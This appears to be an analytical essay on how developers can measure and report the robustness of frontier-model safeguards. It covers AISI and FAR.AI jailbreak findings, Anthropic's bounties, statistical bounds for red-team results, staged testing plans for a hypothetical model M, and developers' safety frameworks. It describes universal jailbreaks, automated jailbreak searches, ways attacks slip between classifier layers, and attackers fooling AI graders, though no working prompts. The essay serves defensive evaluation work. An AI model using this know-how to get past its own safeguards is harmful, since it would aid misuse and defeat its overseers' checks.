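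Newer results on cyber are not encouraging either. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and it held up in multi-step tasks. AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each set of findings. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

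GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models for which FAR.AI's static search found no universal jailbreak. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say how much effort it took or give an exact threshold for "universal", and the jailbreak may be one of AISI's. Either way, Sol's static result did not predict what adaptive attackers would find.

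Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, estimated in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that a determined expert needs weeks to break the safeguards on the best-defended models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. AISI's figure was hours. Its privileged access may explain much of the difference, though the type of harm and the standard for success may also have differed.

M's group has 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. If it had the skill and access of the testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it would probably succeed with time to spare, and *p* would be close to 1. M's developer therefore has to show that ordinary customers take much longer, or that account bans stop them first. There is some reason to think they would take longer. AISI expects a novice to need far more time than its experts, whose recorded times leave out their earlier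 experience. It also cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or beyond a novice's understanding.

The time testers take to break a model's safeguards is hard to compare across years, because their attacks improve as well as the safeguards. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. A model that takes the team seven hours to break this year might have taken them much longer two years ago.

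### Bounties and fees

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on two bounties for breaking the classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But Anthropic considered the prototype impractical to deploy because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

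The second was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The other two used several jailbreaks each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

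The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched weaknesses.

It was harder in another way, because few participants can have worked for as long as M's group would. They averaged about 11 hours, compared with about 16 in the earlier bounty. The total number of hours doesn't show this. Three thousand hours would be enough for fifteen groups to work 200 hours each, but 183 people who each try for two days may never get as far as one team that works for five weeks.

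Anthropic later raised the top reward to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave participants early access. It also tested a newer generation of classifiers for more than 1,700 hours. Anthropic counted 198,000 attempts, which found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence of improvement, especially as the new classifiers refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in live use, but the testing involved about half as much effort as the public challenge.

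Bounties are cheap for the developer. The $55,000 comes to about $15 per hour of participants' time, because nearly all of them earned nothing. Skilled people may decline to work on those terms, or give up once the target looks hard. If M's developer hired a team at $100 an hour (an invented rate), 200 hours would cost $20,000. It would get a known amount of work from people it chose, but they would have little reason to push hard if their pay didn't depend on results. M's developer therefore pays by the hour and adds a bonus for each verified jailbreak.

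### Deciding when to stop

All four winners of Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge completed its eight questions on the sixth or seventh day. If the challenge had lasted only five days, it would have ended with no jailbreak, and Anthropic could have reported that result honestly and still been wrong about the system. The late successes may be due to more practice or to the cash prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day.

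M's developer should therefore fix the stopping point before testing starts. Each team works until it has a verified jailbreak or has used its 200 hours, and the developer records how long each success took. The developer can't stop a team early just because the results look good. If it changes the safeguards during testing, it restarts each team's 200 hours, because the teams spent their earlier hours on a different system.

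A launch date is a poor stopping rule for red teaming. The four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI had not completed a round of testing without finding one, and it expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also argued for release on the grounds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. Those arguments may be sound, but they have to justify the release without evidence that a red team tried to find a jailbreak and failed.

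### What counts as a success

In Anthropic's bounties, a jailbreak that got detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would not have counted as universal, although it would have met FAR.AI's 75% standard. A developer can therefore truthfully report "no universal jailbreak" for a system that gives an attacker most of what they want. M's developer should report whether each team crossed the threshold and the largest share of the attack's steps that the team got working help with.

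OpenAI expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model to carry out a cyberattack. It therefore screens jailbreaks on several prohibited requests, then tries the successful ones on longer tests such as CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may use its tools hundreds of times.

These longer tests also measure the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the CyberGym tasks normally and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The tax can be much higher. Anthropic found that some attacks on Claude cut its score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, but the effect varied so much between attacks that Anthropic worried someone would find one that reduced ability less.

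The grader needs checking here too. In the public challenge, Anthropic found that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions, but one missed success can change the result of a contest to find a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, and warn that attackers can fool AI graders.

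The Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of its severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. M's developer can therefore score its teams' findings against both the framework and its own threshold.

### Testing the layers apart and together

M's developer needs to know which layer failed if a team gets through, and which layer stopped the team if it doesn't. On CyberGym, for example, Sol solved the tasks about equally well with and without the jailbreak when blocking was off, so its protection on those tasks seems to have come from the blocking system rather than from refusals. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks. If the classifiers had had a weakness, little else would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it.

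A model's refusals can improve separately from the system's other safeguards. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. A test of the whole system might have shown no change if the classifiers were already catching most of the requests Sol did not refuse.

Testing each safeguard layer separately misses weaknesses between layers. Anthropic found that its first classifiers were vulnerable partly because one checked the user's messages and another checked Claude's replies, so neither checked the whole exchange. A classifier that checked both together cut successful attacks by more than half in human red teaming. It needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic added a first check that needs little computing power, which brought the total increase down to about 1%.

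Layers can also fail together. Several developers now use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic found that its probe and its external classifier caught different things. But Gleave warned on The Cognitive Revolution that probes can make defences less independent, because they depend on the same internal activity as the model's decision to refuse. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological requests separately from its classifiers. Testers have to attack the full system to find out whether this precaution works.

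M's developer tests in four stages:

1. It switches the classifiers off and attacks the refusal training.
2. It trains a copy of M not to refuse, and attacks the classifiers.
3. It puts both layers back and gives the testers inside knowledge.
4. It gives new teams ordinary accounts on the exact configuration it plans to release, with monitoring and account checks running.

In the last stage, the monitoring staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers. Anthropic uses its standing bounty on deployed models partly for a similar purpose, to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks. If banning a team would end its work too soon, M's developer can instead add the time needed to get a new account, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

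### What automated attackers change

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of A100 GPU time searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to about a thousand chips running for a month. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost about $1 million. M's group could buy less than 2% of that time with its whole $20,000.

The search was useful but did not replace people. With its best universal jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks against the early safeguards and none after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, so even a very large search had evidently missed many that a few experts could find. The card doesn't show how much stronger AISI's jailbreaks were, because OpenAI doesn't give CyberGym scores for them.

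Programs are better suited than people to repeating attacks after every update, because a person who has broken a system once will get bored of trying the same thing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks that earlier testing had found and ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI has also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through contests in which it learns to find new attacks. GPT-Red is currently strongest at prompt injection, so M's developer couldn't rely on a tool like it to find jailbreaks.

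Attackers can use automation too. Running an automated search overnight costs a group money but takes few skilled hours, so a team working only by hand may take longer than a real group would. M's developer lets its teams use any tool that M's group could get, and counts the computing bill against the $20,000. It also runs a larger search of its own to find and fix weaknesses before the teams start.

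### How a red team can mislead

The inventors of the twelve defences tested them against attacks the defences could stop, and many reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A developer that hires weak testers will get similarly reassuring results. One check is to have each team first attack an older system with known weaknesses. If a team can't break that system, its failure to break M is little evidence that M is secure.

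Too little time and withheld access have a similar effect. Testers who get an early version of M, or whose accounts are suspended on the second day with no way to continue, will find less than a patient attacker would. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. Even then, they argue, failing to break a defence can never prove that it is robust. Readers can't interpret such a result unless the report gives the hours spent, the access granted and the version tested.

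OpenAI's extra safeguards cut the success of its best automated jailbreak from 10% to zero, but that doesn't show that they would stop a new one, and AISI's experience over several rounds suggests that a new one may not take long to find. After a fix, M's developer should rerun the original attack, then have the team that found it try to get around the fix, and finally bring in a team that has seen neither the attack nor the fix. It also has to repeat its tests on harmless requests, in case the fix blocks legitimate work.

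The public may never hear about a failure. OpenAI says it mitigated everything the four private organisations found before launch, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how many hours they worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that bounty participants have to sign confidentiality agreements and that developers grade the findings themselves, often by criteria outsiders can't see. Grades can differ widely between developers. Gleave recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that one gave top priority to the kind of finding that another said was "not on our roadmap".

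Developers have good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, at least until they have fixed it. M's developer can withhold the method and still publish the number of teams, their skills and access, the hours each team worked, and every successful jailbreak, including those it has since fixed. If two of ten teams broke M and the developer reported only the eight that failed, readers would estimate *p* at near zero, although the full results suggest about 20%, almost twice the limit.

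## Deciding how much testing a claim needs

Suppose instead that all ten teams had failed to break model M. The developer still couldn't claim that at most about 11% of groups can get past M's safeguards, which is the limit set by its tolerance for harm. Even if one group in five could break M, there would be a more than 10% chance that all ten teams would fail.

### What a run of failures proves

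If each team independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* teams fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A larger *p* is possible, but it would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty. With 30 or more teams, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it, for example, when no patient in a drug trial has had a particular side effect.

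| Teams, all of which fail | Upper bound on *p* | Most that M might add (successful attacks a year) | Cost of the teams' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.20 | $150,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.12 | $300,000 |
| 26 | 10.9% | 0.049 | $780,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.043 | $900,000 |
| 59 | about 5% | 0.022 | $1.77 million |

The costs assume 200 hours per team at an invented rate of $150 an hour, which covers wages, overheads and bonuses. M's developer tolerates 0.05 added successes a year, so it needs 26 teams to try and fail, which takes 5,200 hours of work. If only ten teams tried and failed, M could still add 0.12 successes a year. Each team may also spend the $20,000 that the claim allows for accounts, model use and computing, which could add as much as $520,000 to the cost of 26 teams.

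Some common methods understate the uncertainty that remains when a test records no successful attacks. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, resampling the data from one such test gave an interval from zero to zero for the success rate, while the exact calculation gave an upper bound of 3.6%.

If one team succeeds, the developer needs 41 teams in all to get the bound below the limit, which costs $1.23 million. It has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it plans for 26 teams and hires another 15 only after seeing one success, a model exactly at the limit has a 7% chance of passing instead of 5%.

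A model whose safeguards meet the limit will often fail the 26-team test, because it passes only if no team breaks them. If the true value of *p* were 5%, less than half the limit, the model would pass only about a quarter of the time. At 1%, it would pass 77% of the time. For M's developer to expect the test to show that the safeguards are good enough, *p* therefore has to be about a tenth of the limit.

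### Where the bound breaks down

Teams from the same firm share training, software and ideas, so they may all miss the same weakness. Suppose M's 26 teams came from five firms, and teams from the same firm always succeeded or failed together. The developer would then have only five independent results, and the bound would be 45%. The developer can reduce the overlap by hiring from more firms, but it may struggle to find 26 qualified teams that don't already know one another's methods.

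Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers the developer hires. If one group of attackers in ten always succeeds, and the 26 teams represent only the other nine, the bound becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.109, or almost 20%. Testing with more teams of the same kind could never bring the bound below 10%.

A patch changes the system being tested, so the developer has to restart the count from zero after fixing a jailbreak. The developer should also report the abandoned rounds, because even if the fixes achieved nothing and *p* stayed exactly at the limit, three rounds of 26 teams would have a 13% chance of producing at least one clean round.

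Finally, many attackers try at once. The developer already counts 50 groups a year when estimating harm, but assumes that they work alone. If each group has a 2% chance of finding a jailbreak and the first to succeed publishes it, there is a 64% chance that all 50 end up with one. M's claim no longer holds once a universal jailbreak is published, so the bound doesn't cover the risk after that.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak nobody found

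FAR.AI had to interpret a zero as well, because none of its 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker who tried such attacks one after another would spend, on average, before finding one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-copies

The attacker first runs FAR.AI's eight-request check on each attack, then tests those that pass on 95 more requests, for a total of 103. That is enough to distinguish an attack that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with an 80% chance of recognising the stronger attack and a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one. If one attack in ten passes the first check, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack instead of 103.

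The number of attacks tried is the size of the pool divided by the number of working attacks, with each working attack weighted by its chance of passing both checks. An attacker has to try more attacks if the working ones are mostly variants of one idea, because they are less likely to stumble on one idea than on several.

The formula divides by zero when no attack works, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with three, following the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, as many as three in every 1,000 attacks of the same kind might still work, so an attacker would need at least about 330 attempts on average to succeed. That gives their lower bound of $14,200.

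This is a bound on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If the true average cost were exactly $14,200, a group that spent $20,000 on the search would have about a 76% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. M's group has $20,000, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't rule out that the group could break M by random search if it had FAR.AI's software.

The $14,200 figure also seems to mark the limit of what the test could detect, and shouldn't be read as the price of breaking a particular model. It appears for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, although the models differ in price. It stays the same if the attacker skips the first check, even though skipping it makes the weaker models about 5 to 11 times as expensive to break. For the models that did fail, the estimate depends heavily on how the attacker searches. The typical cost for Gemini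 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to $3,300 depending on the size of the first check. The order of the models never changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Researchers have also tried to forecast failures that a test was too small to show. Suppose a developer has sent each harmful request 100 times and wants to know what would happen after 1,000 attempts. The simplest method uses each request's observed success rate to calculate the chance that it would succeed at least once in that many attempts. This underestimates the risk, because it assigns a zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times, when the true rate might be one in 500.

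Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume instead that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests broken within *n* attempts, then for a larger number *N*

*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α, which comes from fitting the curve, describes how quickly the remaining requests give way. If half the requests broke within 100 attempts and α were 0.4 (invented figures), about 80% would break within 1,000.

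Feng and colleagues tested the method with 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two small models and two graders. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for simple compounding. In one case the true figure was 92.6%, and the method predicted 89.4% while simple compounding predicted 77.2%. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for an attacker who keeps trying.

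Later work makes the method look less reliable. The requests in *Depth, Not Breadth* fell into two groups, some that got past the safeguards on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did. A single beta curve couldn't describe both. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law as attempts increase, which is a reason to distrust extrapolating the curve far beyond the number of attempts tested.

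In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across different prompts, using a test set to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. They estimate each test prompt's probability *q* of producing a harmful answer, which is informative even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They then convert each *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*). The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

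The experiments used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast misuse at 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since the true figure could be 20% when the forecast is 2%. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the chance of a useful answer.

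Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast extended only from 250 prompts to 2,050 but was about 60 times too low.

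A rare kind of input can make the forecast wrong. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common kinds of prompt. A new universal jailbreak is this sort of rare input, so M's developer can use these methods to estimate what an attacker would gain by repeating known attacks, but not to predict whether someone will invent a better one.

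The developer can also measure some rare failures directly, because it has M's weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, where harmful answers are common, and weighting each answer by how likely the real model is to give it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Under the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 answers, all harmless, to show that the rate was below that. The method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so the developer still has to find the dangerous prompts.

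### What cheap and costly tests are good for

A static test is cheap enough for a small developer to repeat, but scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same number of attempts and the same grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating harmful requests unchanged had an apparent success rate of 100% with a check for refusal phrases alone, 50% when an AI model graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by hand. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

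Adaptive red teaming comes closer to a real attack, but its results are even harder to compare. Two developers that each report "no jailbreak in 200 hours" may have hired testers of very different skill.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change a developer's mind. Suppose a model's safeguards are either weak, failing on 1% of prompts, or strong, failing on 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, cuts the odds that they are weak by a factor of about 14. If the two failure rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run cuts those odds by only 23%, which is hardly any evidence. A clean static test is therefore much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones.

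Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, then compares this with a red team that would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If that team fails once, the odds that the safeguards are weak fall ninefold. A static test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much at the lower pair of failure rates. The percentages are illustrative, but a red team's result is informative only if the team is much more likely to break weak safeguards than strong ones. If it would break both 90% of the time, its result doesn't help distinguish them.

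M's developer can estimate *p* better with teams that sometimes fail than with the best testers. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so another success would hardly distinguish M from a better-defended model, though the number of hours it took might.

### A staged plan for model M

M's developer starts with the cheap test and pays for each further stage only if M passes the one before. The prices here are invented. The first stage costs $15,000, of which $5,000 pays for model use and $10,000 pays people to check a sample of the grader's verdicts.

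| Stage | Work | Cost | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static screen | 1,500 fresh attacks, plus harmless requests | $15,000 | No attack works on more than 75% of the cyber requests, and M still answers ordinary questions |
| Pilot | 5 adaptive teams, 200 hours each | $150,000 | No team gets working help with most steps of the attack |
| Full test | 21 more teams | $630,000 | The same |

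If M passes every test, the developer spends $795,000 and can claim that *p* is below 11%, subject to the weaknesses of the bound. The pilot doesn't weaken that claim, because stopping after a success can only make it harder for M to pass.

The screen pays for itself if it has at least a 10% chance of sparing the developer a $150,000 pilot. Two of the four main models in FAR.AI's test failed, so the chance could easily be higher for a developer with new safeguards. A developer whose last three models passed comfortably might save less, but would still want the screen as a baseline for checking later updates.

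The developer also decides in advance what it will repeat after a change:

- If the change can only block more, such as a stricter setting on an existing classifier, it reruns the screen and keeps the teams' results.
- If it retrains M or replaces a classifier, it reruns the screen and hires five new teams. If they all fail, it keeps the old bound, but says that this relies on its judgement that the new version is no weaker. Five failures alone would support only 45%.
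- If the change voids the claim, as looser classifiers would, all three stages start again.

If M changed every month, twelve screens would cost $180,000 a year, while twelve full programmes would cost about $9.5 million. A developer that promised to repeat the full programme after every change would probably stop making small improvements to its safeguards or break its promise.

### When the costly stage is not worth its price

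The teams are worth hiring only if their results could change the decision. If M without safeguards raised a group's chance of a successful attack to only 0.2%, it would already be within tolerance, so the teams' results couldn't change the decision. The developer could skip the teams and spend the money on checking the 0.2% figure.

At the other extreme, the tolerance may be too strict for any number of teams to help. If the developer would accept only one added success in 10,000 years, about 13,500 teams would have to try and fail, at a cost of $400 million. Kaur similarly concludes that, for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger static tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

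In between, each additional team tends to be worth less than the one before. Suppose M's developer thinks, after the screen, that there is a 20% chance the safeguards are bad, with *p* at 50%, and an 80% chance they are good, with *p* at 2%. Bad safeguards would add 0.225 successful attacks a year. The five pilot teams would expose bad safeguards 97% of the time, preventing about 0.044 attacks a year on average, so the pilot is worth $150,000 if a successful attack does more than about $3.4 million of damage.

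If all five teams fail, the chance that the safeguards are bad drops below 1%. The other 21 teams would then prevent only about 0.002 attacks a year, so their $630,000 is worth paying only if an attack does more than about $330 million of damage. The later teams are worth somewhat more than this, because the example leaves out middling safeguards (*p* around 20%), which a pilot misses a third of the time. If "severe" means hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as in OpenAI's definition, all 26 teams are worth paying for. If M's developer means $50 million, the pilot is worth paying for but the full test probably isn't.

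Learning more about attackers can cost less than testing with more teams. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer can make cautious assumptions to keep its safety case simple, or study threats and capabilities further so that it can assume less. If a study of past attacks convinced M's developer that 25 groups a year would try to break the safeguards, rather than 50, the limit on *p* would double to 22%. It would then be enough for twelve teams to try and fail, and the developer would save $420,000, probably far more than the study would cost.

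The developer can't stop after the pilot and claim a bound of 11%. Five teams failing to break the safeguards supports a bound of only 45%, and with that bound M stays within its tolerance only if no more than about 12 groups a year try to misuse it. A small developer that can afford only the pilot therefore has to reduce the number of attackers who can reach M, for instance by offering it only to vetted customers.

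## How developers decide what to release, and to whom

Large developers restrict access too. During 2026, Anthropic offered one model only to vetted organisations and postponed launching others, while OpenAI released one with its most dangerous functions blocked and withheld another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks for such decisions. The frameworks specify when a model needs stronger safeguards, but mostly leave the company to judge whether those safeguards are strong enough.

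### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews both and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may reject the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. The company publishes its findings with each frontier release.

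This makes clear who decides, but it doesn't define "sufficiently" with a numerical threshold or specify the resources an attacker is assumed to have. OpenAI could call the risk sufficiently minimised whether two of 26 red teams had broken a model or none had.

In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a stricter process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. Like a scoped claim, this judgement applies to a specific deployment configuration, but "sufficient" still needs a definition. OpenAI also wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, which leaves unclear whether its review is required.

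The November post lists safety cases among the new processes. OpenAI published guidelines for them in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, but they cover training runs rather than releases, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first drew up in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

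Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once came closer to a scoped risk claim. The version in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 called for red teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. M's developer could turn that standard into a scoped claim by adding hours, dollars and an end date. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

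Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends partly on its rivals' progress, which raises the same difficulty as using competitors' models as a baseline for risk.

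Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", and a company governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Meta's 2025 framework barred the release of a model that the company judged high-risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate". Neither company specifies how much red teaming should support these judgements.

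xAI did set a number. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. Anyone can check such a rule, but it measures an attack success rate without naming an attacker. xAI's Grok 4.5 would have met the standard on FAR.AI's plain requests, since it answered only 4.2% of them, yet FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for it.

The frameworks contain more about attackers in their capability thresholds. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed its members' cybersecurity thresholds side by side. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, who could use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's describe what the model can do but not who would be using it. Meta's describe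 the target, such as a fully patched company network with two-step logins.

Most of the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers. The Forum notes that they generally don't discuss skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it. It also says that "significant" or "meaningful" uplift has no agreed definition, so each developer has to decide for itself when a model has crossed its threshold. M's group, with its 200 skilled hours and $20,000, falls somewhere between unskilled attackers and the skilled, well-funded groups that the frameworks generally leave out.

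### An outside score

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates each one against 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

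Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by adopting the best practice any of the twelve had committed to on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and other measures) | 21% | 54% |
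| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The gap between the median and that achievable score is largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries, and smallest in risk analysis, where even the best existing commitments are weak.

One part of the method closely matches M's calculation. The researchers want each framework to pair an indicator of risk with an indicator of control, so that if the first passes a set level, the second must reach a set level too. For M, using its developer's invented figures, the rule could be that if the unguarded model raises a group's chance of a successful attack above 0.2%, 26 red teams must try and fail to break the safeguards before release. Such a pair depends on a stated tolerance for harm, and every company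 scored below 25% on that criterion.

The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

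These scores rate the companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. A developer could score well on promises it didn't keep, and would score badly if its policy was vague, even if it was careful in practice. The researchers acknowledge this and note that their scores partly reflect subjective judgement. They took their criteria from a scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the researchers, so a company that prefers another approach to risk might dispute the criteria. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. But the finding about vague language is easy to confirm, and developers' decisions in 2026 show the consequences of such language.

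### Vetted access: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company considered the model too good at finding security flaws to release safely to the public. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists comparable schemes at OpenAI and Google, and notes that developers now deliberately keep the models ordinary businesses can buy somewhat less capable than they know their systems to be.

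Anthropic's public reason for releasing the model only to vetted organisations was its capability, not how many hours its safeguards had withstood attack. Evidence of capability can justify keeping a model from the public, but it can't show that the vetted release is safe. That depends on whether the chosen organisations are honest and can keep intruders out of their accounts.

M's developer can estimate how secure the accounts would have to be. Suppose it gives vetted security firms a version of M without cyber safeguards, so that an attack group needs only to take over one firm's account. On the invented figures, each takeover by such a group adds 0.009 expected successes (the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance), so a tolerance of 0.05 expected successes a year allows about 5.6 takeovers a year. That limits each firm's yearly chance of losing an account to such a group to about 5.6%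 if the programme has 100 firms, and about 0.11% if it has 5,000. A programme that is safe at first may therefore become unsafe as it grows, even if the model and the attackers stay the same.

Vetted access can also give a developer time to build safeguards for a public release. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, with strict biology and cyber safeguards. Alongside it, Anthropic released a version without those safeguards, called Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 came out only two months after the April announcement, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date.

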